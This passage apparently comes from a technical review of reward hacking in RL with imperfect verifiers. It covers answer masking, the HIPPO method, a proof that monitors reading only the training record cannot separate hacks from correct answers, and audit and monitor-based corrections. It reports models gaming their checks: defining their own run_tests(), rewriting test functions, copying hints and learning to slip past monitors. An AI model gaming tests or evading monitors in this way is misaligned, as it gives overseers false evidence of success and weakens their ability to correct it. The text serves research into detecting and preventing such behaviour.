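For methods that collapsed late in training, the team reported the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. OM-GRPO therefore beat an early-stopped run, though by only 0.3 points on the Llama model. In a separate test, the models trained on the benchmark questions without their answers, and OM-GRPO beat majority voting by 4.2 points on the smallest model, 4.0 on Llama and 1.4 on Qwen2.5-7B.

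In the ablations, removing only the mask lowered the averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points and brought the collapse back. The team also let answer tokens receive part of the reward's gradient. Training stayed stable at a quarter of the normal weight, slowly got worse at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

The mask covers only the final answer, so the policy could still learn to write "the answer must be 7" at the end of its reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that the reasoning within each group was not becoming uniform, but their main runs lasted only about 350 steps. Masking also doesn't help when most responses share an honest mistake, because the vote still rewards the reasoning that leads to it.

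### Training against memorised answers

A policy that saw a problem before RL can also recall the answer and write an explanation to fit, which earns full reward even when the answer key is perfect. In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (June 2026) proposed pushing the policy away from this behaviour. They put the correct answer into the prompt and use the resulting responses as examples of reasoning from a known answer.

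The obvious objective would be to increase the KL divergence between the policy's normal responses and these hinted ones. This is the reverse of an anchor, since the policy earns more by moving away. Lin and colleagues reject it because its noise grows with response length and because it has no upper limit, so a policy could score well by writing anything that the hinted policy would almost never write. They use a lower bound instead, based on how often a judge model prefers the normal response:

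KL divergence ≥ 2 × (win rate − 0.5)²

A win rate of 0.8 guarantees a divergence of at least 0.18 nats, and a perfect win rate guarantees at least 0.5. Once the policy wins every comparison, diverging further does not increase the reward. In practice, the method, called HIPPO, adds a bonus of 1 to the accuracy and format rewards when a correct response wins more than half of its comparisons.

To imitate memorisation, the team first fine-tuned models on the answers to about 5,000 problems, with worked explanations for only 20% of them, and then ran RL on the same problems. These are average benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

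| Training data | Fine-tuning only | Ordinary RL | HIPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.5% |
| Medicine | 47.4% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

Most of the medical gain over ordinary RL came from two subsets of one benchmark, on genetics and molecular biology. Ordinary RL raised accuracy on the benchmarks, but on the medical training questions it made the explanations behind correct answers worse than they had been after fine-tuning. HIPPO's explanations were better, but it was trained to win pairwise comparisons, so this result partly measures what it was rewarded for. A policy could also learn to win these comparisons by sounding less certain at the start, whether or not it had recalled the answer.

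### Tested and borrowed safeguards

Of these measures, masking has the best evidence, because Ye and colleagues checked runs with and without it against true answers. But they tested it only on answers chosen by majority vote. VeriFree instead trains the answer tokens directly. This is less dangerous when the answer comes from a textbook than from a vote, though it may encourage memorisation. The only evidence for RLPR's filter and VeriFree's group comparison is benchmark scores.

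Several other measures were borrowed from other methods and not tested separately on these rewards. RLPR uses the wider upper clipping bound from DAPO and a small entropy term, but its ablations cover neither. NOVER took its updating schedule from TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during preference training, but applied it to the scoring model.

Zhou and colleagues also borrowed the decision to drop the KL penalty from the studies they cite, which trained models on mathematics with exact answers. Those studies' conclusion may well carry over to VeriFree's short answers, since its reward behaves like an exact match. It is less likely to hold for long free-form answers, where a policy can raise the average token probability without getting the important part right.

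## What no penalty can tell from the verifier alone

KL penalties, reference resets, clipping and entropy control use only the policy, its responses and their rewards, all of which a training run already produces. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (RLVR is RL with rewards from an automatic check), Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that when the verifier accepts some wrong answers and there is no other information about correctness, no method can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

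They assume that the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, never rejects a correct answer, and makes the same mistakes throughout training. The last assumption is realistic for code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time.

### Acceptance and the hacked share

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The average reward is p, and the probability of a correct response is p × (1 − q). Suppose the two change as follows during a run:

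| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, p | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correct responses | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Hacks | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The reward rises by 0.20 while correctness falls by 0.06. If q had stayed at 0.10, the reward would have risen by the same amount and correctness would have reached 0.72.

A growing hacked share doesn't always lower correctness. For small changes,

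change in correctness = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

At the early point in the table, a 0.01 rise in acceptance adds 0.009 to correctness, and a 0.015 rise in the hacked share cancels that gain. Moya and colleagues count a run as reward hacking once the loss from the hacked share is larger than the gain from acceptance.

### Why the hacked share grows

To find out when q rises, they treat training as gradient flow, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. The balance between hacks and correct responses then changes at this rate:

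growth of ln(hacks / correct) = p × (1 − p) × (hack bias + leakage)

Hack bias arises because accepted hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they are. This bias is never negative, and it can compound because the policy generates its own training data.

Correctness-to-hack leakage arises because all responses share the same weights. Suppose rejected programs rarely handle the example inputs in the prompt, correct programs usually do, and hacks handle only those inputs. Moving the policy away from rejected programs makes it more likely to write programs that handle the examples, which can favour hacks even more than correct programs. Leakage can also be negative. If hacks resemble rejected responses more than correct responses do, learning to avoid rejected responses also makes hacks less likely.

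The team tested the formula on a small simulated problem in which they could compute every probability exactly. All runs started at p = 2/3, and the forces below are their values at the start:

| Initial q | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Fell |

They then kept q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then began to fall, while with −3 it rose throughout. Two runs with the same reward and the same initial hacked share can therefore end very differently, depending on the features of the wrong answers that the verifier correctly rejects.

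As the verifier comes to accept every response, the factor p × (1 − p) approaches zero, so the mixture of hacks and correct responses stops changing.

### Two worlds with the same training record

The limits on what a method can do without outside information all follow from a thought experiment about two worlds with the same verifier, initial policy and random choices. In world A, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in world B, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the policy gets the same updates, samples the same responses next time, and receives the same rewards again. By induction, the entire training record is identical, including the weights, probabilities and gradients.

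A monitor that reads only this record therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it has a 90% chance of raising an alarm about the hacks in world B, it also has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm in world A. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because the same verifier scores them.

Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them. Suppose world C is the same as world B, except that the labels of all accepted responses are swapped, so that the correct ones become wrong and the wrong ones correct. Both worlds contain hacks and again produce the same record, so any guess about a particular accepted response is right in one and wrong in the other. The monitor therefore errs with probability at least one half in at least one of them.

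The same swap rules out what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which means lowering the probability of hacks without lowering that of correct responses. At the late point in the earlier example, correct responses have probability 0.48 and hacks 0.32 in world B, and the reverse holds in world C. An update that shrinks the 0.32 group therefore reduces hacks in world B but correct responses in world C. No single update can meet the requirement in both worlds, and a method that uses only the record can't distinguish them.

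### What the penalties do control

An appendix applies this result to three penalties. For a fixed KL penalty, Moya and colleagues show that a policy starting at the reference satisfies

KL divergence ≤ (1 − initial acceptance) / β

change in hack probability ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

These bounds hold for exact gradient flow on the plain objective. If initial acceptance is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.8 nats and the hack probability can't change by more than 0.63. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require a β of 20. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the bound on the change is about 14, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

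The second bound holds for any fixed set of responses, including the correct ones, so a β of 20 would also stop the probability of a correct answer from rising by more than 0.1.

The gradient penalty controls how sensitive the reward is to small changes in the weights. In the simulated problem, training without it raised the probability of one group of accepted responses and lowered that of the other. A heavy penalty reversed this at less than a quarter of the recorded times. The heavy penalty would have helped for a while if the first group were the hacks, but no penalty would have been best if that group were the correct responses. Because the verifier accepts both groups, the rewards can't show a developer which setting to choose.

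The third penalty keeps the relative probability of two accepted responses close to its initial value. It simplifies a method that trains on pairs known to be equally good, but an imperfect verifier can give equal rewards to responses that aren't equally good. Suppose the reference gives a correct answer and a hack equal probability, and the policy has learned to favour the correct answer by 4 to 1. The penalty pulls that ratio back toward 1 to 1, which lowers the share of correct answers from 80% toward 50%.

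### Hacks with a known feature

This worst-case result assumes that any labelling of the accepted responses is possible, even an absurd one. On real tasks, we can rule most of them out. For example, anyone who knows that a program shouldn't rewrite its own tests can dismiss every labelling that marks this as correct. Moya and colleagues state that their result doesn't mean every monitor fails on every task.

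A penalty can therefore work well when its assumption about hacks is true. The KL penalty helps if the reference policy rarely produces hacks, and the gradient penalty helps if hacks sit on sharp peaks of the reward. The theorem only means that the developer needs a reason from outside the training record to believe the assumption.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses a more specific feature. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference between a model's internal activations on the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. They then trained small models on coding problems and let them rewrite the test function. Given one hack and one other response, the hack scored higher on this direction about 97% of the time. For unrelated directions such as verbosity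 and formality, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance.

During training, the researchers lowered the reward of responses with above-average shortcut scores before GRPO normalised the rewards. This suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the same shortcut direction from the model's activations while it wrote its responses. The method needs no labelled hacks, but it needs the researchers' idea of what a shortcut is, which the verifier's rewards don't contain.

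Knowing the verifier's error rate is sometimes useful. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat its errors as random and adjust the updates so that on average they match those from an accurate verifier. This makes sense if the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer and sometimes rejects it, because that answer then earns less on average than a correct one. It helps little with the persistent errors Zhang describes, because a wrong program that always passes still earns the same reward as a correct one.

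Developers can also build more knowledge of the task into the verifier. In some reasoning tasks, a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but models learn to list each example's label instead, which passes a check of the labels. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a stricter check that also requires the answer to work on logically equivalent versions of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of labels fails. In their controlled training runs, training with the ordinary check produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter check eliminated it.

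### Correcting the policy with audits

If nobody knows what the hacks look like, developers can find out by checking whether some accepted responses are really correct. Moya and colleagues call each such check an audit. Held-out judges provide similar information for choosing checkpoints.

The simplest correction, which the team calls raw, estimates the direction in the weights that makes audited hacks more likely and moves the policy the opposite way. This in effect penalizes the hacks that the audits find. Because hacks and correct responses share weights, the correction can suppress both, as it did early in the simulated problem.

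Projected audit correction avoids this by removing the part of the correction that would affect acceptance:

correction = −λ × (h − (h · g / g · g) × g)

Here h is the gradient of the hack probability, g is the gradient of the reward, and λ sets the strength. The remaining correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Since every accepted response is either correct or a hack, any probability the correction removes from hacks must go to correct responses.

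The guarantee has several conditions. The audits must cover all the hacks the policy produces, or at least give a direction that also works against the ones they miss. The correction must outweigh the pressure toward hacks, and it must keep doing so as the policy changes. If these conditions hold throughout, then after time t

hacked share ≤ q₀ × e^(−λκt) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

where q₀ is the initial hacked share, D is the greatest pressure toward hacks and κ measures how well the audits oppose them. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the limit settles at 0.05. The proof also needs accurate audits and a verifier that never rejects correct answers. Otherwise, total correctness could fall even as hacks become rarer.

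The team tested both corrections on Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a table for replacing every digit with a pair, so the answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, and copying it was a hack. Supervised training first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with no KL penalty. These are averages over five seeds on test prompts:

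| Method | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 audits per run instead of 293, and lowered the projected version's correctness by only 2 points. The team counted each audited hack four times to account for the unaudited responses. This is right on average but noisy, and it works only if every accepted response has some chance of being audited.

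The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. On the prompts used to track training, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the raw correction, but the raw correction had caught up by the end. The raw correction is simpler and may be enough in practice.

The experiment was also an easy test for audits. The policy already produced correct answers about 30% of the time, there was one obvious hack, the audit labels were always right, and each correction was at least as large as the GRPO update. In a long reasoning run, an audit might require checking a proof of several thousand tokens, and some hacks might be too rare to appear in the audited sample.

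### Penalising and filtering flagged hacks

When audits cost too much, developers can use an automatic monitor that flags suspected hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the solution, and a policy can hack by defining its own version of that function. Nobody prompted the policy, Qwen3-4B, to do this or taught it how.

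In earlier experiments on the same task, with three seeds for each setup, Qwen3-4B learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After training without any safeguard, it hacked on 79% of test problems. A monitor with access to the ground truth nearly eliminated hacking. The hack rate was about 0% when each flagged response lost 3 points, the same as the reward for passing the tests, and 0.9% when training filtered out flagged responses. In both cases the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole.

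With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented hacking better than filtering. Hacking took over in four filtering runs and one penalty run. Filtering removes a flagged hack from the update but doesn't discourage it, and if the monitor flags most of a batch, the few hacks it misses dominate what is left. At the same monitor accuracy, filtering did about 2 points less harm to coding ability, because a wrongly flagged solution is ignored instead of punished.

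A penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, kept hacking at 0% in all three of those runs. That result did not hold up when Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and trained for 400 steps. Most of their runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still ended in hacking. Every run also included a KL penalty, which didn't prevent hacking either.

They compared these monitors with simulated ones that gave the correct label except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. The simulated monitors did as well or better, even when the real ones were more accurate before training. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes, and the policy learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed. Once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the tests and the monitor together act as a new imperfect verifier. The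 limits that Moya and colleagues proved then apply to any hack that gets past both.

Whether hacking scores higher than honest work also depends on how hard the problems are. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 in nine cases out of ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages about 1.25 after false alarms. If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, they would also average 0.8, and on harder problems hacking would score higher. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, Wu and Tang found that easier problems kept one of their two models solving honestly, but the other still went back to hacking.

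A heavier penalty would make hacking less rewarding, but Wong and colleagues found that frequent or large penalties also made the policy more likely to learn to evade the monitor. When they applied these lessons to two other tasks, medical chat and writing biographies, some of the redesigned monitors reduced hacking to its level before training. All of these runs used a 4-billion-parameter model that answered without a chain of thought, so they don't show how long a monitor would remain effective against a policy that can reason at length.
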